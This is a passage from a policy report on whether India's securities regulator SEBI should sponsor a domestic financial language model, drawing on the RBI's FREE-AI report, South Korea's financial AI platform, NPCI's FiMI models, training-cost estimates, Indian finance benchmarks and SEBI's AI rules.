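The RBI set up a committee in December 2024 to propose a framework for responsible AI in finance, known as FREE-AI. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee, whose other members included an IT ministry official and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India. The RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) contains 26 recommendations. The fourth calls for Indian AI models made specifically for the financial sector, which their developers would offer "as a public good". Pandey later described something very close to this.

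#### The case for home-grown models

The committee gave three main reasons. General language models learn mostly from English and Western text, so they may handle Indian languages badly. Their answers may also be too general for Indian financial law, whereas a model trained on documents from the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator should be more precise. A domestic model would also let India control its behavior without depending on foreign infrastructure.

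The first two reasons are claims about quality, but the committee did not support either by testing general models on Indian financial questions. The events of June 2026 strengthened the third reason, which does not depend on quality. The committee also suggested adapting existing open-weight models.

As an alternative to one large model, the committee proposed small models that each handle one task in one language and one field, such as answering questions in Marathi about credit risk for small businesses. Each model needs fewer resources and would be easier to test because it performs only one task. But covering every combination of, for example, ten languages, five tasks and four fields would mean building and maintaining 200 separate models.

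The RBI's committee left open who would build the models. RBI subsidiaries or industry bodies could develop base models for others to adapt, or companies could develop them and release them publicly. SEBI's committee is asking market participants a similar question about joint development. Since the RBI's committee wanted the training material to include SEBI's documents, the two regulators could in principle share a base model and its cost.

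#### Shared infrastructure for small firms

There is better evidence for sharing infrastructure. In early 2025 the RBI surveyed 612 of the institutions it supervises and found that only 127, or 21%, were using or developing AI. None of the urban co-operative banks in the smallest category used it. Smaller institutions lacked staff and computing power, often saw little business case, and asked for low-cost places to experiment safely.

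The committee proposed several forms of help:

- a public store of standardised financial data, with privacy protection, under the joint control of regulators, industry and academics;
- a sandbox with data, computing power and base models, where firms could test a product before launch;
- "landing zones", which are ready-made computing environments that small firms could rent and pay for by use.

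The committee suggested that the RBI consider initially setting aside 50 billion rupees (about $575 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Reserve Bank of India proposes framework for AI adoption*) for shared data and computing. The RBI could add 10 billion rupees a year for five years, for a total of 100 billion. The committee did not estimate how much of this a language model would need. It said that the RBI should not judge the investments strictly by their returns.

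Even with cheap computing, a small firm might still struggle to monitor its AI models. Of the 127 institutions in the survey that used AI, only 18% kept audit logs and 21% checked whether a model's performance declined as conditions changed. Many of these institutions were large banks. A sole proprietor using a shared SEBI model would be even less likely to notice if the model's answers got worse.

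#### Liability

The committee wanted financial firms to compensate customers in full for losses their AI causes, whoever built the model. But supervisors would normally give a firm that had followed the safeguards a chance to correct a first failure before punishing it. The safeguards include incident reporting, independent audits and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail.

This approach favours large firms, which can afford audits and red teaming. A small firm would qualify for leniency only if the operator of a shared model did most of this work for all its users. The committee did not settle whether a firm that compensated a customer could recover the money from a public body that supplied a faulty model. SEBI would face the same question, and brokers would probably raise it early.

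#### Progress by late 2026

The RBI has publicly carried out little of the plan. At the end of May 2026 it was still assessing the recommendations, but it had nearly finished drafting rules that take the report into account and cover how to manage the risks of models, including AI models. The committee had said the RBI could have the sandbox running within a year. In its goals for 2026-27, the RBI said it would "initiate steps" towards one and also listed a set of principles for AI in finance.

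The annual report mentions no decision on the 50 billion rupees and no home-grown language model under development at the RBI, though the payments body NPCI has its own model. There appears to have been no later announcement of either. SEBI's committee is therefore considering an idea that has been before the RBI for over a year, without a working model to copy.

### South Korea's financial AI platform

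South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates banks, insurers and securities firms, made a similar complaint in December 2024. It said the main open-source models were trained mostly on English and general text, and so lacked fluency in Korean and expertise in finance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chair Kim So-Young Chairs 'Financial Sector AI Council' Meeting*. The FSC planned to help firms choose existing models and give them better Korean data, rather than build a national financial model.

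The data, a large collection of Korean financial text, came first. Firms could apply for it from 31 March 2025, Asia Business Daily reported. They can use it to adapt or test a model. A small insurer could, for example, run two models on the same Korean insurance terms and choose the one that made fewer mistakes. SEBI could similarly publish questions and correct answers based on its circulars, which would help firms whether or not it built a model.

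The Financial Sector AI Platform opened on 22 December 2025. Experts select AI models, applications and data they consider suitable for finance, and firms can try them in a test environment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chairman Kwon Daeyoung of the FSC*. This lets a firm reject an unsuitable model before it spends money on hardware. The platform also has a forum where users can ask experts questions, and a showroom of successful projects.

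Korea Credit Information Services, the country's central credit data agency, runs the platform. The FSC had earlier chosen it to lead a "Financial AI Data Library" in which companies could combine and reuse data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Allows Reuse of Pseudonymized Financial Data*.

Financial technology start-ups and established institutions can both use the platform, which could save them the cost of comparing models themselves. But the FSC does not appear to have published user numbers, fees (if any) or measured results in the platform's first year. It is also unclear who pays to run it. No special liability rule seems to apply. A firm that picks a model from the list and adapts it is probably responsible for what the model then does, but the firm could fairly complain if the experts had overlooked a serious flaw.

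South Korea's Financial Security Institute, the financial sector's security body, has developed an independent safety evaluation for financial AI. Its ten criteria cover hallucination, bias and security threats, among other risks. The institute planned trials with financial firms in the second half of 2026 and a full launch in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026). The Financial Services Commission (FSC) also introduced updated AI guidelines for financial firms in June (FSC, 2026).

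Demand for the platform may also depend on South Korea's network separation rules. These have long required financial firms to keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which makes hosted models hard to use and favors open models that they can run in-house. After a meeting on the threat from Anthropic's Mythos, the same model that worried Pandey, the regulator responded partly by announcing in May 2026 that it would relax the rules so that firms could use more AI, according to the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). Some firms may then prefer a hosted frontier model to anything on the platform.

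#### Sharing without pooling customer records

Two other shared projects in South Korea are narrower than a general model. One is a platform the FSC launched on 29 October 2025, where all of the country's financial companies, about 130, can exchange data on phone scams in real time, according to the FSC's *AI-based Anti-phishing Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) Launched* (2025). Because the platform covers every company, a small lender can see warning signs from frauds that first hit a large bank.

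The Financial Security Institute has also been promoting a joint fraud-detection model based on federated learning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stopping Financial Fraud*. Each firm trains a model on its own records and sends only the trained model to be merged with the others. The joint model can learn from fraud at every firm without any firm handing over its customers' transactions.

Federated learning could let brokers help train a SEBI model without showing their records to competitors. Some privacy risk remains, because an attacker can sometimes work out from a trained model whether a particular record was in the training data. The RBI committee also described this risk. Federated learning suits fraud detection better than a compliance assistant, because the assistant can learn most of what it needs from public rules.

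### One model for many firms

The more firms share, the further a mistake can travel. These four systems share different things, so their errors would spread in different ways.

| System | What firms share | How an error could spread | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleHunter | A detection tool and the patterns it has learned | A misleading pattern raises honest customers' scores at many banks | RBIH |
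| India's fraud registry | Reports of suspicious transactions | A wrongly listed customer meets suspicion at other banks | The bank that made the report, or RBIH |
| South Korea's AI platform | A selection of models, data and tests | A flaw in a popular model reaches every firm that chose it | Each firm, by changing models |
| South Korea's joint fraud model | Models that firms trained separately | One firm's badly labelled records distort the merged model | The Financial Security Institute |

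When firms share an AI model, a single error can affect all of them at once. Suppose 200 investment advisers each use a different compliance tool, and each tool independently has a 5% chance of misreading a new SEBI rule. On average, ten advisers will get the rule wrong, and it is almost impossible that all 200 will. If they all use one tool with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still ten, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 get the rule wrong and a 95% chance that none do.

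In this example, sharing makes the worst case much worse without making mistakes more common. In trading or lending, similar mistakes can also reinforce each other. The RBI committee warned that firms with similar models might all sell, or all stop lending, at the same time. A compliance assistant carries less of this risk because misreading a disclosure rule does not move prices.

However, a shared mistake is easier to find and correct. The committee suggested that people check a sample of AI decisions, for example 1%. Suppose each of the 200 advisers asks 20 questions a week, and one in 20 concerns the misread rule. An adviser who checked 1% of the answers would find the mistake about once in two years. If the advisers pooled their checks, they would find it about twice a week, and the operator could then fix it for everyone. Pooling requires users to report errors, which they will avoid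 doing if they expect a penalty. The committee therefore recommended that regulators not punish a firm merely for reporting an incident if it disclosed everything and corrected the problem in time.

It also proposed a register of the AI models in use across the sector, so that regulators could see when too many firms depended on the same one. Firms should have a fallback, and a model that detects its own failure should return "unavailable" instead of a poor answer. These measures would apply to a public model too. If SEBI's model became the standard tool for small firms, it would create the concentration the register is meant to reveal.

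A free public model could also drive out private suppliers. A company that sells compliance software to small brokers cannot easily compete with a free product sponsored by the brokers' own regulator, and brokers might choose that product simply because it seems safer. Pati's answer for MuleHunter was that it complements the systems banks already have, and at least one large lender, the private bank working with Ashoka University, still saw a reason to build its own. The RBI committee proposed making base models public and letting companies compete to build on them. South Korea preserves more competition because its platform offers a choice of models, although the supplier of a model that the experts leave out may struggle to find customers.

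Updates may be the hardest part for a public body. Mules change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a tool that RBIH updated slowly would catch fewer of them each month. Approval rules can also cause delays. Until April 2026, South Korean firms with special permission to offer a generative AI service faced a longer procedure to change the model behind it. The FSC now lets them make simple, low-risk changes immediately with a written confirmation, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026). SEBI could apply the same distinction to a shared model, with a quick check for small corrections and a full round of tests before replacing the model for every firm at once.

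## Specialised financial language models and general ones

India can afford a specialised language model for the securities market. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, has already made one for payments by adapting a French open-weight model, and the computing would have cost only a few million rupees at government rates. It is less clear that such a model would answer questions about SEBI's rules better than a general model that is given the text of the rules. No published test seems to compare the two directly.

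### Four ways to build a specialised model

To train a model from scratch, developers start with random parameters and an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Sarvam, SEBI's partner for AI phone calls, used 16 trillion tokens for Sarvam-30B, according to Business Today (2026). Indian financial text could supply only a tiny part of such a collection. When NPCI gathered and filtered it, about 0.7 billion tokens remained, one for every 23,000 that Sarvam used. A securities model trained from scratch would therefore still learn mostly from general text.

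Developers can take an open-weight model and train it further on narrower material, such as SEBI's circulars. The model learns the vocabulary and how the concepts relate, but it can lose abilities it had before. To limit the loss, developers mix in general text and change the parameters only slightly at each step.

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the task it will perform. An expert writes a question, such as which documents an investment adviser must give a new client, and a good answer to it. The developers then adjust the model's parameters until its answers resemble the expert's. This works well for teaching a format or a procedure but poorly for teaching rules that change, because the model may keep giving the old answer after SEBI amends a rule.

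Retrieval gives a model relevant text without changing its parameters. Software splits SEBI's rules into passages and stores a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. When an adviser asks a question, the software converts it into numbers the same way, finds the passages that match best and adds them to the prompt. The model answers from those passages and can cite them. If SEBI amends a circular, the operator replaces the text and the next answer can reflect the change.

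Developers often combine these methods. NPCI used further training and then fine-tuning, and it connected the finished model to live payment records.

### The cost of computing

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

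Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 700 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 50 billion × 700 billion = 2.1 × 10^23 operations. Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs. If each one performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the training takes 525 million GPU-seconds, or about 146,000 GPU-hours.

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, arranges cheap access to such chips. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed eight H100s at 1,224 rupees an hour in March 2026, or 153 rupees per chip. The government advertises a lower rate of 65 rupees an hour for its pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, according to its press office, PIB. The table shows the cost of four training runs at both rates.

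| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at 153 rupees | Cost at 65 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: 50 billion parameters, 700 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10^23 | 146,000 | 22.3 million | 9.5 million |
| Further training: 24 billion parameters, 68 billion tokens | 9.8 × 10^21 | 6,800 | 1.04 million | 440,000 |
| Further training: 24 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1,000 | 153,000 | 65,000 |
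| Fine-tuning: 24 billion parameters, 110 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^19 | 11 | 1,700 | 700 |

SEBI would probably pay a price in between. Outlook Respawn gives a range of 65 to 92 rupees for subsidised access, and 92 rupees is the list price less 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports the same 40% rate for most work, including applications for a single industry, and a full subsidy for foundation models. Business Standard (2026) reports that government agencies can apply, so SEBI would presumably qualify.

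At about 97 rupees to the dollar, even the largest run in the table would cost only about $230,000. But the formula assumes that everything works the first time and that the chips never slow down. The second row matches NPCI's model in size and data, yet NPCI used 64 H100s for almost ten days, or about 15,200 GPU-hours, more than twice the estimate. Part of the difference is wasted work, because NPCI ran the longest phase for 12,900 steps but continued from the version saved at step 8,000.

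Sarvam's experience suggests that the gap between estimated computing cost and total project cost is much larger when a model is trained from scratch. Sarvam-30B uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the formula its 16 trillion tokens needed about 160,000 GPU-hours, worth about 24 million rupees. Outlook Business put the cost of Sarvam's whole project at 2.47 billion rupees, about a hundred times as much. That figure presumably also covers a larger model and many experiments.

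The table also leaves out the costs of data, staff, testing and answering users' questions. NPCI's paper lists 30 people at NPCI and 11 at Nvidia. If 20 of them had worked on the model for a year at 3 million rupees each, an invented but plausible figure, their pay would have been more than 20 times the cost of the computing. Answering questions requires hardware for as long as the service runs. Renting a server with eight H100s for a year at the list price would cost about 10.7 million rupees, far more than the computing used to adapt the model.

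### BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to train a financial model from scratch is BloombergGPT, which the data company Bloomberg presented in *BloombergGPT* (2023). It had 50 billion parameters and was based on the design of BLOOM, an open model. About half of the 708 billion tokens in its training data were financial. The financial data included news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). Bloomberg tested the model on five public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones.

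BloombergGPT beat earlier models by a wide margin at judging the sentiment of financial text, recognising company names and answering financial questions, according to *FinGPT* (2023). Training took 650,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.67 million, according to the same paper. This is over four times the GPU-hours in the first row of the table, mostly because Bloomberg used older chips.

OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had not built for finance, in the same month, March 2023. Within the year, GPT-4 had done better than BloombergGPT on several of the same public tests, including questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT probably kept an advantage on tasks that depended on Bloomberg's private systems, such as turning plain requests into the company's own query language, since a general model would have seen few examples of them.

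*FinGPT* also pointed out that a financial model goes out of date quickly and is expensive to retrain. A model that stored SEBI's rules only in its parameters would have the same problem.

### NPCI's financial model

NPCI first tried to build its payments assistant by writing careful prompts for a general model. According to *FiMI* (2026), NPCI's paper on the replacement model, the general model handled terms such as UMN (Unique Mandate Number) poorly and gave different answers when staff repeated a question. Every change to a procedure meant rewriting the prompts. The paper gives no scores for this attempt, and the methods it lists do not include retrieval. A glossary in the prompt might have solved part of the problem.

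NPCI then compared four small open-weight models and chose Mistral Small 24B, from the French company Mistral. It assembled 30 trillion tokens of public text, filtered them down to 2.2 trillion and used 68 billion for further training. The first phase used mostly general text, the next used half financial text, and the last concentrated on Indian finance. For this last phase, another model wrote 1.8 million questions and answers based on the Indian material.

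The result, FiMI Base, scored 65 on NPCI's test of financial reasoning, compared with 54 for the original Mistral model. On a set of 5,300 Indian finance questions, it scored 50, compared with Mistral's 40. Software generated those questions from text that NPCI had held back from the training data, so they resembled the material the model had just been trained on. An outside test might show a smaller gain.

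The further training also lowered FiMI Base's score on a programming test from 66 to 35, and its score on general knowledge from 67 to 52. NPCI restored most of the programming ability with 18 billion tokens of general instruction data, nearly 90% of it mathematics and code.

#### Teaching the model a job

FiMI is meant to help UPI users with failed payments and with mandates, which are standing permissions for a company to collect recurring payments. It has to choose the right tool, such as one that looks up a transaction or pauses a mandate, and give that tool the right details.

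NPCI's staff wrote about 600 sample conversations by hand, then tested several models for generating more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but NPCI rejected both because they ran only in the cloud, which conflicted with its compliance rules. NPCI instead used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B on its own premises. Of 183,000 conversations the software produced, about 108,000 passed NPCI's automatic checks.

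When NPCI fine-tuned the model on these conversations alone, the model's score for looking up transactions rose from 7% to 89%, but its score for following general instructions fell from 79% to about 12%. Adding financial questions did not help, but making 15% of the training examples general instructions brought the second score back up to 74%. A SEBI model fine-tuned only on compliance questions could fail in the same way and, for example, ignore a request to answer in one paragraph.

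The final model, FiMI Instruct, was much better than Mistral's instruction-following version at the harder tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,076 conversations that people wrote for the test. A model loses marks for missing a necessary action or taking an unnecessary one.

| Task | Mistral, English | FiMI, English | Mistral, Hindi | FiMI, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a transaction | 88.9 | 93.5 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
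| Summarise all mandates | 83.8 | 94.7 | 67.9 | 93.4 |
| Fetch one mandate | 33.6 | 76.2 | 7.2 | 75.5 |
| Pause a mandate | 15.4 | 42.0 | 4.1 | 40.5 |
| Cancel a mandate | 33.3 | 77.4 | 14.6 | 76.7 |
| Resume a mandate | 35.3 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Fine-tuning helped most with procedures specific to NPCI and least with looking up a transaction, which Mistral could already do. It also nearly closed the gap between English and Hindi on most tasks. But a score of 42 for pausing a mandate is poor, and cancelling a mandate cannot be undone.

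NPCI compared FiMI only with other open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show that FiMI would beat a frontier model from early 2026 given the same tools and a good description of each.

#### FiMI in use

FiMI runs NPCI's UPI Help Assistant across India. It works in English, Hindi, Telugu and Bengali, according to Millennium Post's *NPCI announces domain-specific AI language Model FiMI built for India’s payments ecosystem*. The Next Web (2026) reported that it was serving over a million users by June. NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, told the outlet that Indian banks and technology companies should build small models that are "sharp, specific, and as deterministic as possible".

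In September NPCI introduced a second model, FiMI Banking, for work inside banks, and HDFC Bank is to help develop it further. NPCI calls it a "sovereign compact model", although it is based on Google's Gemma, Retail Banker International reported. NPCI has also chosen Nvidia's open Nemotron models for its next payments model, according to The Paypers. NPCI, India's most experienced builder of financial language models, has therefore chosen one French base and two American ones. If SEBI uses "domestically governed" the way NPCI uses "sovereign", a foreign base would be acceptable.

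NPCI published the tests for FiMI Banking along with the model. They include 799 scripted conversations and 1,000 simulated tasks, all with invented customers, so any bank or developer can run a competing model on them.

### Indian base models

SEBI could also start from an Indian model. In February 2026 Sarvam released two open-weight models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which it had trained from scratch in India on IndiaAI's computers, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Each uses only a small share of its parameters for any one token, about 10 billion in Sarvam 105B, so they cost less to run than their size suggests.

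Sarvam AI described its larger model, Sarvam 105B, as "within a narrow margin of frontier models". In April, an independent assessment, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), gave it 18 on an index of general ability, against 33 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model of similar size. Sarvam 105B did beat two comparable models at some tasks that involve using tools.

Sarvam released an upgraded model, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November. In the company's tests, its average score on eight tool-using tasks rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1 (葉, 2026, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*). Sarvam says the model matches Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, at less than a fifth of the price (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*). A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes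 of memory, so SEBI or a medium-sized broker could run a capable Indian model on its own premises without a data centre.

In July, Sarvam also announced a platform on which banks, government bodies and start-ups can fine-tune and run their own models, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). General release was due in late 2026. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company is also planning a model with over a trillion parameters.

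The other main candidate comes from BharatGen, a team led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and one of the 12 that the IndiaAI Mission chose to support. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters, uses 2.4 billion at a time and covers English and 22 Indian languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. BharatGen has also published a finance model, FinanceParam.

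Foreign developers are also working on Indian languages. In October 2026 Nvidia described giving Nemotron 3.5 Super further training on Indian text. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 languages for this training, mostly by translating English documents, and another 327 billion in ten more languages. By comparison, NPCI had about 36 billion tokens of Hindi to choose from after filtering. A regulator could hardly match Nvidia's effort, but it would not need to, because it could use the open-weight model.

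### Tests on Indian finance

The test closest to a compliance assistant's work is IndiaFinBench, which has 406 questions on documents from SEBI and the RBI. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) gave 12 general models questions together with the relevant passages and told them to use nothing else. This setup is like retrieval in which the search always finds the right passage.

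The models scored between 75% and 90% when software compared their answers closely with a reference. Part of the shortfall was due to formatting, since the software could reject "19,000 crore" where the reference had "Rs. 19,000 crore". When a separate small language model judged the answers instead, the scores rose to between 87% and 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth place to first. A regulator that chose a model based on one published score could easily pick the wrong one.

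Under the strict method, the models averaged 84% at finding the right rule or threshold, 78% at questions about dates and about which version of a rule applied, and 67% at arithmetic. The arithmetic weakness is fairly easy to work around, because a model can pass the numbers to a calculator. Confusing an old rule with its replacement is more dangerous for an adviser, because SEBI amends its circulars often and both versions may look equally official.

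Even small models did reasonably well. Gemma 3 4B, which Pall ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, scored 79% under the strict method and 87% with the judge. A careful reader with no background in finance or law got 80% on 60 of the harder questions, though one person is a weak baseline. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

Models do much worse when they have to answer from memory. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions from Indian government and professional exams. On the finance questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 71% and GPT-4o 55%. BharatGen's earlier model, Param-1, scored 31%, and Sarvam-1 29%, hardly better than guessing among four options. Both Indian models have only two to three billion parameters, and foreign models of that size did little better. The test did not include the newer Sarvam models,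 which are many times larger.

Nearly every model did better in English than in Hindi, by ten percentage points in the case of gpt-oss-120b. Many of the finance questions were really mathematics problems, which may explain why gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-4o on finance but not on agriculture or law.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 36% on BhashaBench's finance questions and 77% on IndiaFinBench. The tests differ too much for the passage to explain the whole gap. Devane and colleagues also scored open models by which option they assigned the highest probability, without letting them work through the problem. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if a model mainly lacks the text of the rules rather than the ability to read them.

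SEBI would not have to write all its tests from scratch. *FIND* (Das, Vishal and colleagues, 2026) provides 18,900 financial reasoning questions in English and five Indian languages, and *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) proposes a benchmark for accountancy. SEBI would still need questions about current securities rules.

### Hallucination and retrieval

A language model that cannot answer a question correctly can decline or guess. Artificial Analysis tests which models do by asking factual questions and scoring them from −100 to 100, with a point added for each correct answer, a point subtracted for each wrong one and no points for declining. In April, Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72. A score of −60 means 60 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, so both models answered far more questions than they should have.

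These scores are for answers from memory, so they do not predict how often Sarvam's models would be wrong when given SEBI's circulars. They do suggest what could happen when a search fails. Suppose the software finds the right rule for 95 questions out of 100, and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, about as well as the best model on IndiaFinBench. About 90 answers will be right and about five will be wrong because the model misread the rule. For the other five questions, the software has not found the right rule. A model that declines to answer those gives about five wrong answers in total, while one that guesses gives up to about ten.

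Retrieval therefore reduces hallucination most when the operator also trains or instructs the model to stop if the passages do not contain the answer. Fine-tuning helps with this. NPCI included examples of failed lookups in FiMI's training so that the model would ask for missing information instead of inventing it. A compliance assistant would need to do the same, because users often omit important details. An adviser who asks what to disclose, for example, may not mention whether the client is a person or a company. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) examines how models handle such incomplete financial queries.

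Citations also help, because users can check the answer against the rule. But a genuine citation can refer to a circular that SEBI has since replaced. The operator would have to mark old rules as withdrawn and exclude them from ordinary searches, but keep them available for questions about past conduct. SEBI is better placed than any AI company to do this, since it knows which of its rules are in force. A well-kept, machine-readable collection of current rules might improve compliance tools more than a new model would, and every supplier could use it.

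### When specialising is worthwhile

Running costs give SEBI little reason to choose a specialised model over a general one. Suppose 5,000 small firms each ask 20 questions a week, and each question takes 5,500 tokens, most of them retrieved rules. That comes to about 29 billion tokens a year. Sarvam charges about $0.15 per million tokens for its newest model, so the annual bill would be around $4,300. A frontier model might cost a hundred times as much, which would still be less than $100 a year per firm.

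Prices are also falling. Sarvam cut its price from $0.44 per million tokens in the November upgrade. A specialised model that saves money today may therefore compete with a cheaper and better general model next year. NPCI's approach limits this risk because the team can reuse its training examples and tests when a better base model appears, and repeat the adaptation for a few million rupees.

Language is a stronger reason, though mainly for tools that serve investors. In the queries NPCI studied, 62% of users wrote in Hinglish, which is Hindi written in English letters with English words mixed in. Brokers and advisers work with rules and filings that are mostly in English, so a general model is likely to be adequate for them. The newest open-weight models are also improving in Indian languages.

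Control is a reason to run the model in India, but a general open-weight model on SEBI's own servers would protect investigation files as well as a specialised one. Specialising helps with control only because it can make a small model good enough to replace a frontier model that SEBI cannot run itself. NPCI was in this position when it turned down the two models that wrote the best training examples.

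Frontier models are still better at work that needs difficult reasoning, such as comparing a company's accounts over several years or testing a trading firm's defence. Fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter model on compliance questions would not give it that ability, but it could teach the model SEBI's own procedures, such as how to fill in a report or query an internal database. No general model has seen examples of these procedures, and judging by FiMI's record, learning them would bring the largest gains.

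SEBI could settle much of this with a small experiment. Compliance officers could write 500 questions about current rules, including some that depend on a recent amendment and some that have no answer. SEBI would then test a frontier model, a general open-weight model and an adapted version of that open-weight model on these questions, all with the same search software. The adapted model would have to lead by more than two percentage points, since a gap that small could easily be chance with 500 questions.

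## The rules for AI in India's securities market

SEBI already holds firms responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they get from others. A broker that followed a wrong answer from the proposed model would probably be liable for the result, even if SEBI had sponsored the model. SEBI has promised more detailed guidelines on firms' use of AI but apparently had not issued them by early December 2026.

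### The binding rules

SEBI issued its first AI rules in 2019 in three circulars, one for brokers and depository participants, one for MIIs and one for mutual funds. The circulars only required quarterly reports on any AI or machine-learning system in use. Firms must state on the reporting form what the system does, whether they built it or used a supplier, and what safeguards prevent abnormal behaviour. Compliance is one of the uses listed on the form, so a broker that looked up rules with the proposed model would probably have to report it. SEBI could use the reports to see how many firms depend on the same tool, but it receives them after the quarter ends, too late to stop a wrong answer from spreading.

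In February 2025 SEBI amended its regulations on intermediaries to make a firm that uses AI solely responsible for the security and privacy of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for complying with the law. This applies whether the firm designed the tool or obtained it from a supplier, and however little it uses the tool. SEBI made matching changes for exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. Investment advisers and research analysts have been under a similar rule since December 2024, and they must also tell clients how far they use AI.

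Pandey repeated at an industry conference in August 2026 that SEBI-regulated entities are responsible for their use of AI tools, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). The regulation makes no exception for a tool from a public body. SEBI wrote the rule broadly, so it would probably cover a free model that SEBI sponsored, even if a broker argued that it had not obtained the model from a supplier.

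### The June 2025 consultation paper

The 2025 regulation establishes who is responsible for an AI tool but not how firms should use one safely. SEBI tried to address this in June 2025 with a consultation paper on principles for the responsible use of AI. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) mentions the paper as background to the coming guidelines. The consultation paper is a proposal, so firms are not required to follow it.

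The proposed principles cover governance, disclosure to investors, testing, fairness, and data privacy and cybersecurity. Each firm would put a senior manager with technical knowledge in charge of its AI models. It would agree with outside suppliers on performance measures and on remedies if a model performed badly. It would test a model away from its live systems before using it, monitor it afterwards, and keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least five years.

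These duties suit a large broker that commissions its own software. A sole proprietor has no senior manager to appoint and could hardly negotiate performance measures with the operator of a national model. The final guidelines would have to let such a firm rely on the operator's tests and records.

SEBI proposed lighter treatment, which it called "regulatory lite", for AI that does not directly affect clients. Only some of the principles would apply to a firm that used AI for internal purposes such as compliance or surveillance. A tool that recommended shares to clients would have to meet all of them.

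The proposed model could fall on either side of this line, even when it is used only for compliance. If an adviser asks it when an annual report to SEBI is due, a wrong answer may cost the adviser a late fee. If a broker asks it how much notice a client must get before a forced sale, a wrong answer costs the client money. SEBI could classify each use by who would bear the loss from an error, but firms would find that harder to apply than a list of exempt departments.

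Dewan argues in *AI Roulette* that tiered guidelines are needed to get the benefits of AI in investment advice and compliance while containing its opaque and potentially catastrophic risks. A tiered approach is sensible because the full set of duties would discourage small firms from using AI even for harmless tasks.

### The sandbox and the promised guidelines

On 24 October 2026 Pandey said SEBI was exploring an AI sandbox, a controlled environment where firms would test new tools while SEBI worked out safeguards, IANS reported. Press accounts do not connect the sandbox to the domestic model, but SEBI could sensibly test the model there before launch. That test would not show how well the operator kept the model up to date when rules changed later.

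In the same speech, Pandey said SEBI was finalising guidelines on the responsible use of AI. They would be tiered, like the 2025 proposal, and include accountability standards, data controls, human oversight and "kill switches", which let someone stop an AI system immediately. In mid-November he promised detailed guidelines "soon". According to Prokerala, they would also require disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions. Business Today reported that SEBI was still preparing them on 21 November. There is no sign that it has issued them since.

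A kill switch clearly suits software that places orders. For a compliance assistant, the equivalent would be the power to withdraw a wrong answer or switch off the service. A broker can stop using the model, but only the operator can shut it down for everyone, which might leave thousands of firms without a compliance tool until it returned.

In October, Pandey also said that brokers' duties under the graded compliance framework would vary with their size, their exposure to clients and their reliance on technology. Small brokers would presumably face lighter duties because of their size. But if greater reliance on technology brings stricter duties, a small broker that adopted the proposed model could lose some of that relief, unless SEBI exempted it.

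| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a firm using the proposed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting circulars, 2019 | Binding | Brokers, MIIs and mutual funds would probably have to report the model |
| Rule on responsibility for AI, February 2025 | Binding | The firm answers for the output it relies on |
| Consultation paper, June 2025 | Proposal | None yet |
| AI sandbox, October 2026 | SEBI is exploring it | None yet |
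| Detailed guidelines, promised in November 2026 | Apparently not issued | Probably duties on disclosure and human oversight |

### IOSCO's supervisory toolkit

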